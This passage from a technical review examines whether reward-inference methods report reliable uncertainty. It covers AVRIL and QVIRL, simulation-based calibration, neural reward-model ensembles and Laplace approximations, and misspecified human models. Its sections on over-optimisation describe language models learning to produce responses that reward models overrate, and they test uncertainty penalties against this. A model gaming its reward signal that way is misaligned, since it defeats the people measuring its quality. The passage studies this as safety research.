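The third term shrinks the spread. In the earlier Bellman example, with γ = 0.9, the implied reward was 2.3. If the Q-value and the continuation were independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, the reward would have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.9²) = 1.35. But a single Q-function fixes both numbers, so the implied reward is exactly 2.3. A bell curve's density at 2.3 is highest when the curve is centred there and infinitely narrow.

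Only the second term prevents a complete collapse. For a step whose implied reward is 0, under AVRIL's standard prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the terms that depend on the bell curve's variance v add up to ½(1 − λ) ln v − ½v, which is highest at v = 1 − λ. The variance is therefore 0.8 at λ = 0.2 and zero at λ = 1. More demonstrations of the step don't change the variance, because each repetition strengthens both terms equally, so the spread here depends only on the programmer's choice of λ.

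The second term also pulls the mean towards the prior, so the approximation is centred in the wrong place. For an implied reward of 1 and λ = 0.5, the same calculation gives a mean of 0.40.

Experiments show the same sensitivity to λ. In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues ran AVRIL on a 3 × 3 grid where the sampler's standard deviations were mostly between 40 and 64. With λ = 0.1, AVRIL's distribution was essentially the prior. With λ = 0.2, its standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine squares, and with λ = 0.5 it was practically zero in eight. The collapse came at a lower λ than in the hand calculation, which covers one step in isolation. Bajgar and colleagues add that Chan and van der Schaar give no guidance on choosing λ.

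AVRIL does imitate well. Chan and van der Schaar found that it predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics in the intensive-care records at least as accurately as the alternatives they tried. They also found that, in a small gridworld, the standard deviation of the reward was highest where the demonstrator rarely went, as it should be. But this pattern can't show whether the standard deviations are the right size.

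### QVIRL's correlated Q-values

Bajgar and colleagues' own variational method, QVIRL, published in August 2026, gives the Q-values a joint distribution instead of fixing them. For each state and action, a neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a short list of numbers called an embedding. The more similar two embeddings are, the more strongly the method correlates their Q-values. These correlations matter, as they do for compared rewards, because choices in a state depend only on the differences between its Q-values. The Bellman equation also links each Q-value to those of the states that follow.

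QVIRL then derives the rewards from the Q-values, as ValueWalk does. If an action leads to a single next state, whose value is V′, the variance of its reward is

Var(R) = Var(Q) − 2γ Cov(Q, V′) + γ² Var(V′).

With variances of 1, a correlation of 0.8 and γ = 0.9, this comes to 1 − 1.44 + 0.81 = 0.37. Leaving out the correlation gives 1.81, nearly five times as much. So if the Q-values have the right individual variances, ignoring their correlation makes the reward distribution too wide.

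QVIRL still makes several approximations. It assumes that the Q-values follow a joint bell curve, while some reward posteriors in the 3 × 3 grid had a long tail of very negative values. The value of the next state is the maximum of several uncertain Q-values, which isn't bell-shaped even if each Q-value is. QVIRL handles this with Charles Clark's 1961 method, which takes the Q-values two at a time and replaces each maximum with a bell curve that has the same mean and variance. QVIRL also approximates the Boltzmann probability of an action averaged over the uncertain Q-values, because no exact formula exists for this average.

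QVIRL's training objective also differs from the ELBO, and this difference could matter more. The ELBO averages the logarithm of each action's probability over q, while QVIRL averages the probability first and then takes the logarithm. A wide distribution can score well under QVIRL's objective by explaining different choices with different reward functions. Suppose A wins 80 of 100 comparisons with B, and the prior for the reward gap has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. Every distribution that predicts an 80% share on average fits the data equally well, so the objective favors the one closest to the prior. Solving QVIRL's published objective for this case gives a standard deviation of about 2.4, compared with 0.25 for the exact posterior. With 10,000 comparisons, QVIRL's standard deviation would still be about 2.4. QVIRL may therefore greatly overstate the uncertainty when there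 are many observations of the same choice.

### The test on 100 gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL and AVRIL with ValueWalk on the 100 random 8 × 8 grids described earlier. They drew each square's reward from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, and used the same distribution as every method's prior. A simulated person with β = 2 provided five demonstrations of up to five steps each, so at most 25 of the 64 squares appeared in the data. They also gave every method the grid's dynamics and the correct β.

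| Measure (average over 100 grids) | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% intervals that contain the true reward | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| 90% intervals that contain the person's true action probability | 91% | 91% | 73% |
| Log density at the true reward (higher is better) | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward distribution | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's action predictions (0 to 1) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

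AVRIL is overconfident, but narrow intervals are only part of the problem. If its means were right and every standard deviation were too small by the same factor, 52% coverage would imply standard deviations 43% of the correct size. That would lower the log density by about 1.4, but it fell by 5.1. The rest of the drop has to come from wrong means, or from a few squares with extremely narrow distributions. Bajgar and colleagues find that AVRIL's means are biased towards the prior. Widening all its intervals by a constant factor could restore the coverage, but it wouldn't correct the means.

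A method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also have reached QVIRL's 90%, because the true rewards came from the prior. Its log density would have been about −2.52, not much worse than the −2.43 of the long ValueWalk run. Twenty-five steps evidently reveal little about any individual square. They reveal more about combinations of squares, such as which of two routes is better, and the action predictions depend on those combinations. QVIRL's action predictions are 0.21 from ValueWalk's, not much closer than AVRIL's at 0.25. The results are good evidence that QVIRL avoids AVRIL's collapse, but much weaker evidence that it gets the correlations right. They also don't test many repeated choices, where QVIRL's objective looks most doubtful.

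Bajgar and colleagues developed two of the three methods and ran the comparison. But they tried to be fair to AVRIL by modifying it to use the grid's rules and choosing the λ that brought it closest to ValueWalk on 10 separate grids. A user without a trustworthy sampler couldn't choose λ that way.

### Simulation-based calibration

The coverage figures above come from simulated people whose true rewards are known, so they don't depend on a reference sampler. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, turned this kind of test into a general procedure. For reward functions, it works as follows:

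1. Draw a reward function from the prior.
2. Simulate a person's choices under that reward function, using the human model.
3. Run the algorithm on these choices and draw, say, 99 independent samples from its answer.
4. Count how many of the samples lie below the true value of some quantity, such as the reward of one square. This count is the true value's rank, from 0 to 99.
5. Repeat with new reward functions and plot a histogram of the ranks.

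If the algorithm is exact, the true value is another draw from the same distribution as the samples, so every rank is equally likely and the histogram is flat. If the algorithm's distributions are too narrow, the true value too often lies below or above nearly all the samples, and the histogram is U-shaped. Distributions that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and a wrong centre tilts the histogram to one side. For the earlier algorithm that halves the standard deviation, 41% of the ranks would be in the outermost tenth of the histogram.

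Talts and colleagues ran the procedure on a simple linear regression with 10,000 simulated datasets. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo produced a flat histogram, but a popular automatic variational method produced a heavily tilted one because its estimates of the slope were far too low. A variational method can therefore get the centre of the posterior wrong as well as its spread, even on a textbook problem.

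The result depends on which quantity the researcher ranks. For the two correlated rewards, the independent approximation would give a U shape for r(A), a deeper U for the sum and a hump for the difference. An algorithm that returns the prior would pass the check for all three. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) show that this failure can be caught by also ranking quantities that involve the data. They particularly recommend the likelihood, because samples that ignore the data fit the data worse than the true reward does.

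The histogram averages over the whole prior, so errors can also cancel. An algorithm that overestimates rewards in one region and underestimates them in another might still produce a flat histogram. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) therefore focus the test on the region that matters for the observed data. They draw true values from the posterior given the real data, simulate additional data from each, and run the algorithm again on the real and simulated data together. In one of their examples, this version detected a sampling problem that the original procedure missed.

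Neither version can reveal that the human model is wrong. Talts and colleagues say that the procedure checks only the computation, and Modrák and colleagues agree that it can't detect a mismatch between the model and the process behind the real data. The simulated person in step 2 always follows the human model, so the simulated choices are all independent. An exact algorithm would therefore pass even if its real data were the clerk's repeated entries. The version by Säilynoja and colleagues starts from the real records, but it still uses the human model to generate the additional choices.

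A researcher can simulate people who depart from the human model, such as people who repeat their answers or have a different β. Coverage will then fall, and the size of the fall shows how much that departure matters, but not which departures real people make.

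## How trustworthy is the spread of a neural reward model?

A grid of 64 squares has 64 unknown rewards, few enough for a long sampling run to provide a reference. A reward model for a language model is a neural network, and training can adjust billions of its weights. The reward posterior is then a distribution over those weights, which determines the spread of any particular score.

### Why nobody computes the full posterior

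A bell curve over n weights needs a covariance matrix with n² entries. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses small networks to score the movements of simulated robots. Such a network with 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has about 5,400 weights, so its covariance matrix has about 29 million entries. The matrix for a language model with 4 billion weights would have 16 billion billion entries.

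The true posterior has many peaks, unlike a bell curve. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves every output unchanged, so each peak has a vast number of copies, and networks at other peaks may make different predictions. MCMC could in principle visit several peaks, but every step requires running all the data through the network. When Zhou and Biyik used MCMC for the last layer alone, a session of 60 questions took 13 hours. Practical substitutes estimate uncertainty in only some of the weights, or measure something easier to compute than the posterior.

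### Curvature around one solution

The Laplace approximation gave the standard deviation of 0.25 for 80 wins in 100 comparisons. For a network, it fits a bell curve around the weights that ordinary training finds.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, applies it to the last layer. The language model turns each response into a list of numbers, z, called an embedding, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The curvature matrix and the standard deviation of a reward are

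H = Σ p(1 − p)(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI and √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

The sum is over the comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, and p is the predicted probability of that preference. The prior precision, λ, is the inverse of each weight's prior variance.

The data determine the sum, but a person chooses λ. If the training comparisons never differed in some feature, the sum adds nothing in that direction and the variance is 1/λ. The spread for unfamiliar responses, where a warning would be most useful, therefore depends mainly on λ.

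Zhou and Biyik set λ to 1,000 for the Laplace method in their experiments. *RewardUQ* searches for settings that do well on held-out preference labels. Neither paper bases λ on prior knowledge of the person's rewards. If the reward gap were the only weight, adding 1,000 to the curvature of 16 would cut the standard deviation from 0.25 to 0.03. A real network has many weights that affect the score by different amounts, so the same λ might have a much weaker effect.

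*RewardUQ*, like earlier work, also leaves out the factor p(1 − p) to reduce the computation needed for updates. Without this factor, the curvature in the example is 100 instead of 16, and the standard deviation is 0.10. The standard deviation is too small by a factor of 2 for evenly matched options and by a factor of 10 when one option wins 99% of the time. *RewardUQ* multiplies all its standard deviations by a single scaling factor, which can't correct both errors.

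Laplace-LoRA, introduced in 2024, extended the method beyond the last layer. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a language model's original weights and trains small additional matrices. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) gives the covariance as the inverse of the sum of the curvature and λ, centred on the ordinary fine-tuned weights, so raising λ narrows the spread without moving the centre. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that the exact curvature still takes too much computation, so Laplace-LoRA estimates it for each layer separately. Ignoring the correlations between layers makes the variances of individual weights too small, for the same reason that the independent approximation to two correlated rewards gave a variance of 0.19 instead of 1.

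*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) reduces computation by estimating uncertainty only in the final layer, which has about 512 parameters. It treats the language model's learned representation of a response as certain.

### Disagreement between models

An ensemble consists of several reward models, and its spread is the standard deviation of their scores. The size of the spread depends on what makes the models differ.

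Suppose five models with different random starting points are trained on the same 100 comparisons, and each has only one weight, the reward gap. They all estimate the gap as 1.386, so their disagreement is zero, although the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.25. Suppose each model is then trained on 100 comparisons drawn with replacement from the originals. The share of wins varies between models by about 0.04, which moves the estimated gap by 0.04/0.16 = 0.25, so resampling gives the right spread in this simple case. If the records were 25 judgements entered four times each, resampling would still give 0.25, because it treats the records as independent, as the posterior does.

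Large networks reach different solutions from different starting points, but these differences are not guaranteed to match the posterior. *RewardUQ* preserves diversity by penalising each model for moving far from its own random start, and tunes the strength of the penalty. It also keeps the rewards centred on zero. Without this centring, one model might score A and B at 1.386 and 0 while another scores them at 101.386 and 100. Both predict the same choices, yet the standard deviation of A's score across the two models is 71.

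Most ensembles are small because each member requires another training run. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) calculates that with five members, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%. Even if the members were perfect draws from a Gaussian posterior, the estimated standard deviation would have a 9% chance of being less than half the true value.

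Dropout imitates an ensemble with one network. It computes the score repeatedly, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time. Zhou and Biyik use a dropout probability of 0.3. If 64 hidden units contributed equally to a reward gap of 1.386, this setting would give the gap a standard deviation of 0.11, whether the network had been trained on 100 comparisons or 10,000. Training can change how much each unit contributes, but the dropout probability is fixed in advance and doesn't fall as evidence accumulates.

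### PreferenceEKF

Zhou and Biyik's own method, PreferenceEKF, lets the weights vary in only 200 directions. For the robot tasks, it works as follows:

1. Train the network on eight labelled comparisons, recording the weights along the way.
2. Use 200 of the recorded versions to find the directions in which the weights moved.
3. Start with a bell curve over positions along these directions, with a variance of 0.07 in each.
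4. Choose the comparison expected to provide the most information, and ask for a label.
5. Update the bell curve with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool in robotics that treats the network as linear near the current estimate.
6. Return to step 4.

The covariance matrix has only 40,000 entries, and each update uses only the latest answer. A session takes 12 minutes, compared with 13 hours for last-layer MCMC. However, the method assigns no uncertainty to directions in weight space that the matrix does not cover.

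Two noise settings also affect the spread. The first is the variance of an answer around its predicted probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this variance is p(1 − p), or 0.16 when one option wins 80% of the time. PreferenceEKF uses a constant 0.07 instead, so each such answer counts as about 2.3 answers. The second setting adds a variance of 0.0001 in every direction before each update, which keeps the spread from shrinking so far that new answers no longer change the estimate. Zhou and Biyik chose both values and the initial variance by a rough search, and found that performance was sensitive to all three.

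The illustrative calculations below apply these settings to an 80% share of wins. They treat the reward gap as the only weight and start the Kalman filter from a flat prior.

| Method | What sets the width | Standard deviation, 100 comparisons | Standard deviation, 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | Data | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Laplace, λ = 1,000 added after training | Data and prior precision | 0.03 | 0.020 |
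| Laplace without p(1 − p) | Number of comparisons | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Ensemble, different starting points only | Differences left after training | 0 | 0 |
| Large ensemble, resampled data | Data | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Dropout, 64 equal contributions | Dropout probability | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Kalman filter | Two noise settings and data | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The Kalman filter is overconfident after 100 comparisons and much too uncertain after 10,000. Settings that work well for a session of 60 questions may therefore be wrong for a larger dataset.

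Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 tasks involving simulated walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes. A simulated person supplied the labels and got 5–15% of them wrong. PreferenceEKF learned to predict preferences faster than a five-member ensemble, dropout and Laplace, and about as fast as last-layer MCMC. With five sampled models per method, its average log-likelihood on new comparisons was −0.22, against −0.52 for the ensemble and −0.77 for dropout. Dropout did worse than always predicting 50%, which would score −0.69.

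Zhou and Biyik also measured calibration, in three runs of one walking task. PreferenceEKF had the lowest expected calibration error of the five methods, meaning the smallest average gap between a predicted probability and the share of such predictions that come true. PreferenceEKF came second to the ensemble on the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. None of the methods predicted preferences well with labels from real people. Zhou and Biyik suspect this is because the labels came from many people with different preferences.

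### The in-context reward model

The model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) does not use a distribution over weights. It reads N example comparisons in its prompt, infers what kind of response they favour, and judges a new pair on that basis. It outputs a utility and a confidence score for each response and combines these into a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. The mean is the Bradley–Terry probability for the two utilities. The two confidence scores determine the concentration, τ, and a larger τ means a narrower distribution.

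This Beta distribution is over the probability that people prefer A to B, not over the rewards of A and B. It also doesn't capture how errors in one comparison relate to errors in another. An agent couldn't use it alone to calculate, for example, how bad a plan involving many responses might be.

The variational training objective multiplies the penalty for departing from a uniform prior by λ/N. Hong and colleagues prove that, for a single comparison, the best concentration is τ = 2 + N/λ. They use λ = 0.1, so with 16 examples τ is 162, whereas ordinary Bayesian updating on one label would give 3. The objective gives that label the weight of 160 labels, which makes the result an extreme case of a cold posterior.

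More training data doesn't change this concentration. If 80% of people prefer A in a large set of similar comparisons, the same derivation gives a Beta distribution with a standard deviation of 0.12 at N = 1 and 0.03 at N = 16, whether there are a hundred training comparisons or a million. As with AVRIL, the designers' choice of λ sets the width. Hong and colleagues tried three values and kept the one with the lowest error in a steering test.

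In that test they reversed a fraction of the examples and checked whether the model reversed its judgement on the same fraction of new moral dilemmas. The average discrepancy was 0.099 with 8 examples and 0.076 with 64. In a separate experiment on safety comparisons with 32 examples, the penalty cut the discrepancy from 0.25 to 0.10. The penalty therefore helps the model follow mixed examples, but the test measures only which response has the higher utility, so it can't show whether τ is right.

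### Calibrated labels and uncertain rewards

Most calibration tests for neural reward models check label predictions, which can be perfectly calibrated even when the reward uncertainty is wrong. Suppose two reward models each predict a 50% chance that someone will prefer A to B. The first estimates a reward gap of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, which means the options are almost equally good. The second estimates a gap of 0 with a standard deviation of 5, which means one option is probably much better, but it's unclear which. If people choose A in half of such comparisons, both models have an expected calibration error of zero.

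A second answer about the same pair would help distinguish the two models. Under the first model, two independent answers from the same person agree about 50% of the time. Under the second, they agree 85% of the time, because the first answer usually reveals the better option. A test with one label per pair cannot detect this difference. An agent that picks the worse of A and B would lose almost no reward under the first model but could lose a lot under the second.

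All the methods tested in *RewardUQ* had expected calibration errors below 0.1. But the test set includes every comparison in both orders, so a model that always predicted 50% would have an error of zero. *RewardUQ* also tests the upper and lower limits that each method puts on a preference probability, and those errors were all below 0.01. This measure penalises a limit only when the observed share falls outside it, so an interval from 0 to 1 would also have an error of zero. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a ranking score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones.

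The Laplace last layer did best on that score in most settings, but an ensemble of last layers beat it on one of the three training datasets. Starting from a language model already fine-tuned to judge responses often mattered more than the choice of method. These results are useful for predicting labels, but they don't show whether a 90% interval for a reward contains the true reward 90% of the time.

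### Why models that share a mistake agree

Ensemble members usually learn from the same labels and often start from the same language model. If the labels favour long answers regardless of quality, every member can learn to overrate length. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each member's error into a part c that all members share and an individual part u. With J members,

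variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

The shared part cancels when one member's score is subtracted from another's, so the disagreement between members depends only on u.

For example, suppose the shared part of the error has a variance of 0.75 and the individual part has a variance of 0.25. The standard deviation between members is then 0.5, but the error of a five-member average has a standard deviation of 0.89. Using 0.5 as the spread would give 90% intervals that contain the true reward only 64% of the time. Using a hundred members would raise this to 66%.

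Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can detect a shared error of this kind from the scores alone. If every model gives long answers an extra point, the scores are the same whether people value length that much or the models are all wrong. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as an exact answer to a mathematics problem. In their tests on real reward models, a panel of four reduced error only about as much as 1.5 independent models would.

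### Do uncertainty penalties curb over-optimisation?

A language model trained against a reward model learns to produce high-scoring responses, including ones that the reward model overrates. Beyond some point, the scores keep rising while the real quality doesn't, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. An uncertainty penalty lowers a response's score when that score is uncertain.

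Two papers from 2024, both summarised by Hahami and colleagues, popularised the use of reward model ensembles to reduce reward hacking. Coste and colleagues found that reward hacking fell when they used the lowest score in the ensemble, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles helped, but the members could share mistakes, and the lowest score sometimes worked less well than the mean.

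Hahami and colleagues derive both rules from one formula. For a bell-shaped distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the adjusted score is

m − s²/(2k),

where k is normally the weight on keeping the language model close to its original behaviour. Suppose response X has a mean score of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and response Y has 2.5 and 0.2. At k = 0.5 their adjusted scores are 2.00 and 2.46, so Y wins. If the reward model reports only half the correct standard deviation for X, its adjusted score is 2.75, and X wins.

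Halving the standard deviation removes three quarters of the penalty. Coste and colleagues tune the size of their penalty, and Hahami and colleagues suggest that this tuning may compensate for poor calibration. Tuning can work if every standard deviation is too small by the same factor, but it can't restore a penalty for a shared mistake that produces no disagreement.

A direct test in August 2026 found little benefit from an uncertainty penalty. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and used five reward models to choose one solution per problem. The plain average of the five scores chose a correct solution for 12 problems. With the uncertainty penalty, the average chose a correct solution for 13. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 fewer correct solutions to 5 more. The average of all five did better than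 individual models, by 2.8 percentage points, and overstated quality less.

This is weak evidence against penalties in general. The small model produced at least one correct solution for only 41% of the problems, so there was little room to improve. Choosing among 32 finished answers also puts less pressure on a reward model than thousands of steps of training.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports a more encouraging result for a method that discounts rewards when the members of an ensemble or the human annotators disagree. The method kept safety violations near zero when Singha added 10–30% random noise to the annotations, while violations under the alternatives rose steadily. But random noise is a favourable case for this approach because it tends to create disagreement, which a prejudice shared by all the annotators would not do.

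Other recent methods try to measure uncertainty better without an ensemble. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests whether a small change to the reward model's weights would change its rating of a response from better than the alternatives to worse. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of intervals from the errors on held-out data and can guarantee their coverage. The standard guarantee applies to new cases that resemble the held-out ones. As training changes the language model, it produces responses unlike those in the reward model's data, and the intervals can lose their coverage on these responses.

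## What happens when the model of the person is wrong?

With unlimited computing power, researchers could use the exact posterior instead of short chains, independent bell curves or small ensembles, but the posterior's spread would still depend on the human model. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, defines a model as misspecified when none of its parameter values could have generated the data. For reward inference, this means that no reward function, combined with the human model, produces choices the way the person does. Jewson notes that more data reduce the influence of a poor prior but generally can't make up for a wrong likelihood.

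### The best-fitting wrong reward

Suppose a person clearly prefers A to B and B to C, but presses the wrong button 20% of the time. The better option then wins 80% of comparisons in every pair. The Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce this, because an 80% share implies a reward gap of 1.386 both between A and B and between B and C. The gap between A and C would then be 2.77, and A would beat C 94% of the time.

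With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the likelihood is highest when the gaps in reward between neighbours are 0.97. The predicted shares are then 73%, 73% and 87%, which are all wrong. The posterior still narrows around this reward function because small differences in fit add up. If another reward function gives each answer a log probability that is 0.01 lower on average, its likelihood after 1,000 answers is lower by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. As data accumulate, the posterior settles on the reward function whose predictions have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real choices.

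When the human model is wrong, the best-fitting reward also depends on which questions the person answers. If 90% of the comparisons were between A and C and the rest were split evenly, the fitted gap between A and B would be 0.72 instead of 0.97 for the same person. If the human model were correct, the mix of questions would affect only the spread of the posterior.

### Two formulas for the width

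Jewson describes what happens with large datasets. Under standard mathematical conditions, a misspecified posterior still approaches a bell curve, centred on the best-fitting wrong reward, with covariance

H⁻¹.

H is the Hessian, the curvature matrix of the negative log-likelihood. As under a correct human model, a sharper peak gives a narrower posterior.

The estimate would also vary if someone collected the data again. Its covariance across datasets is

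H⁻¹JH⁻¹,

which statisticians call the sandwich covariance because J sits between two copies of H⁻¹. J is the variance, across datasets, of the slope of the log-likelihood at the best-fitting reward. The slope there is zero on average, but chance tilts it one way or the other in any particular dataset, and the peak moves accordingly. It moves further if the tilt is large (a large J) or the hill is flat (a small H).

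If the human model is correct, J equals H and the sandwich covariance reduces to H⁻¹, so the posterior's width matches how much the estimate varies between datasets. If the model is wrong, the width and this variation can differ, and a 90% interval may not even contain the best-fitting wrong reward 90% of the time.

When the model is wrong, the posterior standard deviation can be too small or too large. For the person who presses the wrong button, the two formulas show that it is 7% too small for the gap between A and C and 12% too large for the position of B relative to the midpoint of A and C.

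### Repeated judgements and a preference for long answers

The sandwich covariance gives the right width for the 100 records that were really 25 judgements, each entered four times. The curvature H is still 100 × 0.16 = 16, so the posterior standard deviation is 0.25.

Each judgement enters the slope four times, so it contributes 4² × 0.16 = 2.56 to the variance. With 25 judgements, J = 64, and the sandwich variance is 64/16² = 0.25, so the correct standard deviation is 0.5. If the 100 records had been independent, J would have been 16 and both formulas would have given a standard deviation of 0.25.

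Dependence weaker than exact copying also lowers coverage. Suppose five people give 20 answers each, and any two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, which raises the correct standard deviation from 0.25 to 0.43, and coverage of the nominal 90% intervals falls to 67%.

Calculating J correctly requires knowing which records belong together, and public datasets often don't include this information. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a website where people vote on which of two anonymous language models gave the better answer. In its simulations, sandwich intervals were nearly identical to intervals from resampling the votes. But the usual forms of both methods treat votes as independent, so their agreement can't rule out repeated voters. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out that the Arena data don't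 identify voters and one person may have voted several times.

A judge who favours longer answers causes a different kind of error. Suppose A is better than B by 1.0, but the judge adds 0.386 to A's score for being longer. A again wins 80% of comparisons, and the posterior centres on 1.386. The Bradley–Terry model is not misspecified in Jewson's sense, because a gap of 1.386 predicts the 80% win rate exactly. But that gap includes the judge's preference for length, and the designer wanted to learn only the difference in quality.

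The two errors look similar in a small dataset but not in a large one. In these calculations, the typical error is the root mean square distance between the estimate and the true gap.

| Records | Stated standard deviation | Typical error, each judgement entered four times | Coverage of "90%" intervals | Typical error, judge favours length | Coverage of "90%" intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
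| 100 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 59% | 0.46 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 59% | 0.39 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 59% | 0.39 | 0% |

With repeated judgements, the estimate still converges to the truth, and doubling the standard deviation would fix the coverage at every sample size. The length preference makes the estimate converge to the wrong number, so no fixed widening factor can restore the coverage, and tempering wouldn't move the centre of the posterior.

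Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, found that longer answers tended to win more votes on Compar:IA, a French government website similar to Chatbot Arena. They started with 137,293 votes and adjusted for formatting, vocabulary and which model wrote each answer. An answer's odds of winning were still 8.3% higher for each standard deviation of extra length. Adjusting for all the presentation features moved 36 of the 116 language models by at least ten places in the ranking.

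But longer answers may be more complete, so some or all of this effect could reflect real quality. The adjusted rankings didn't clearly match outside tests of capability any better. If the whole effect were bias, it would add ln(1.083) = 0.08 to the reward gap between two answers that differ in length by one standard deviation. In the 80% example, the posterior standard deviation would fall below 0.08 after about 1,000 independent comparisons, and the bias would then be larger than the stated uncertainty.

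The same circumstances can cause both errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions might change what paid raters prefer. If raters' reactions are correlated, the data contain fewer independent observations than they seem to. If the reactions consistently favour one kind of answer, averaging does not remove the bias, even when the raters are independent. The paper proposes ways to test this hypothesis but does not measure the effect.

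### Which errors preserve the ranking of policies

A wrong human model has more opportunities to mislead the learner when behaviour spans many steps. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that has unlimited data on a person's behaviour but assumes the wrong rule for how the person acts. The learner chooses a reward function that reproduces the behaviour exactly under the assumed rule. The human model is robust to the error if this reward function always ranks policies in the same order as the true one.

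In the Boltzmann model, as with comparisons, a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, so the ranking stays the same. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point for a closely related model. The scale still matters when a system compares the reward with a known price or a fixed penalty.

If the error in β varies between choices, the learner can misjudge which things the person values more. Suppose someone chooses food carefully, with a β of 2, and wine carelessly, with a β of 0.5. The better food is worth 1 more to them than the alternative, and the better wine is worth 2 more. A learner that assumes a β of 1 for both infers gaps of 2 for food and 1 for wine. If it can provide only one of the two improvements, it will choose the better food, although the person would rather have the better wine.

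Skalse and Abate prove that a uniformly wrong β is the only error guaranteed to preserve the full ranking of policies under the Boltzmann model. If the learner only needs to find the best policy, the guarantee extends to anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often, such as the person who presses the wrong button 20% of the time. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour is not robust to any error, even by this weaker standard.

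A wrong discount factor or a wrong model of how actions change the world can break both guarantees. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that nearly correct values would produce similar rankings, but left the question open. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measure the distance between reward functions on a scale called STARC, where 0 means the same ranking of policies, 1 means the opposite ranking, and about 0.5 means that the two are nearly unrelated. They prove that if there is any error in the discount factor or in the dynamics (the probabilities of each next state), however small, the distance cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

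Their explanation for the discount factor uses a world in which someone can go straight to a destination or stop at another place on the way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct route is worth 1. The first leg of the detour has a reward of −90, and the second has a reward of 102 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.90, the person values the detour at −90 + 0.90 × 102 = 1.8, so they usually take it.

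A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 could explain the same behaviour with a second leg worth 100.88, because −90 + 0.91 × 100.88 is also 1.8. But at the person's own discount factor, this reward makes the detour worth only 0.79, less than the direct route. The learned reward function then ranks the routes in the wrong order, even though the learner predicts every choice correctly.

For the dynamics, they describe a slippery grid where someone who tries to go right moves right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for all three moves average 1, as do rewards of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. (The numbers are again illustrative.) A person would behave the same way on the slippery grid with either reward function. On dry ground, where an attempt to go right always succeeds, moving right would earn 1 under the first function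 and −1 under the second. A learner that wrongly assumes the ground is dry could therefore conclude that the person likes moving right, when they would avoid it on dry ground.

Skalse and Abate also consider small, arbitrary changes in behaviour. Someone who slightly prefers A, with a reward gap of 0.02, chooses it 50.5% of the time, while someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.5% of the time. A bias of one percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. After 100 comparisons, the posterior standard deviation is 0.2, so either preference remains plausible. After a million, it is 0.002, and the posterior puts nearly all its probability on the wrong preference.

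### When a better human model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also prove that for any dataset of continuous actions, they can construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. In their example, the learner observes one action, at the top of a scale from 0 to 1, and infers that the person likes high values. The person actually likes low values but hugely overvalues a tiny region around that action. Shrinking the region brings the person's overall behaviour as close to the assumed model as desired. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the person's bias has to target exactly the actions in the dataset.

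Their more optimistic theorem limits the error in the reward. If θ stands for the unknown reward parameters, then

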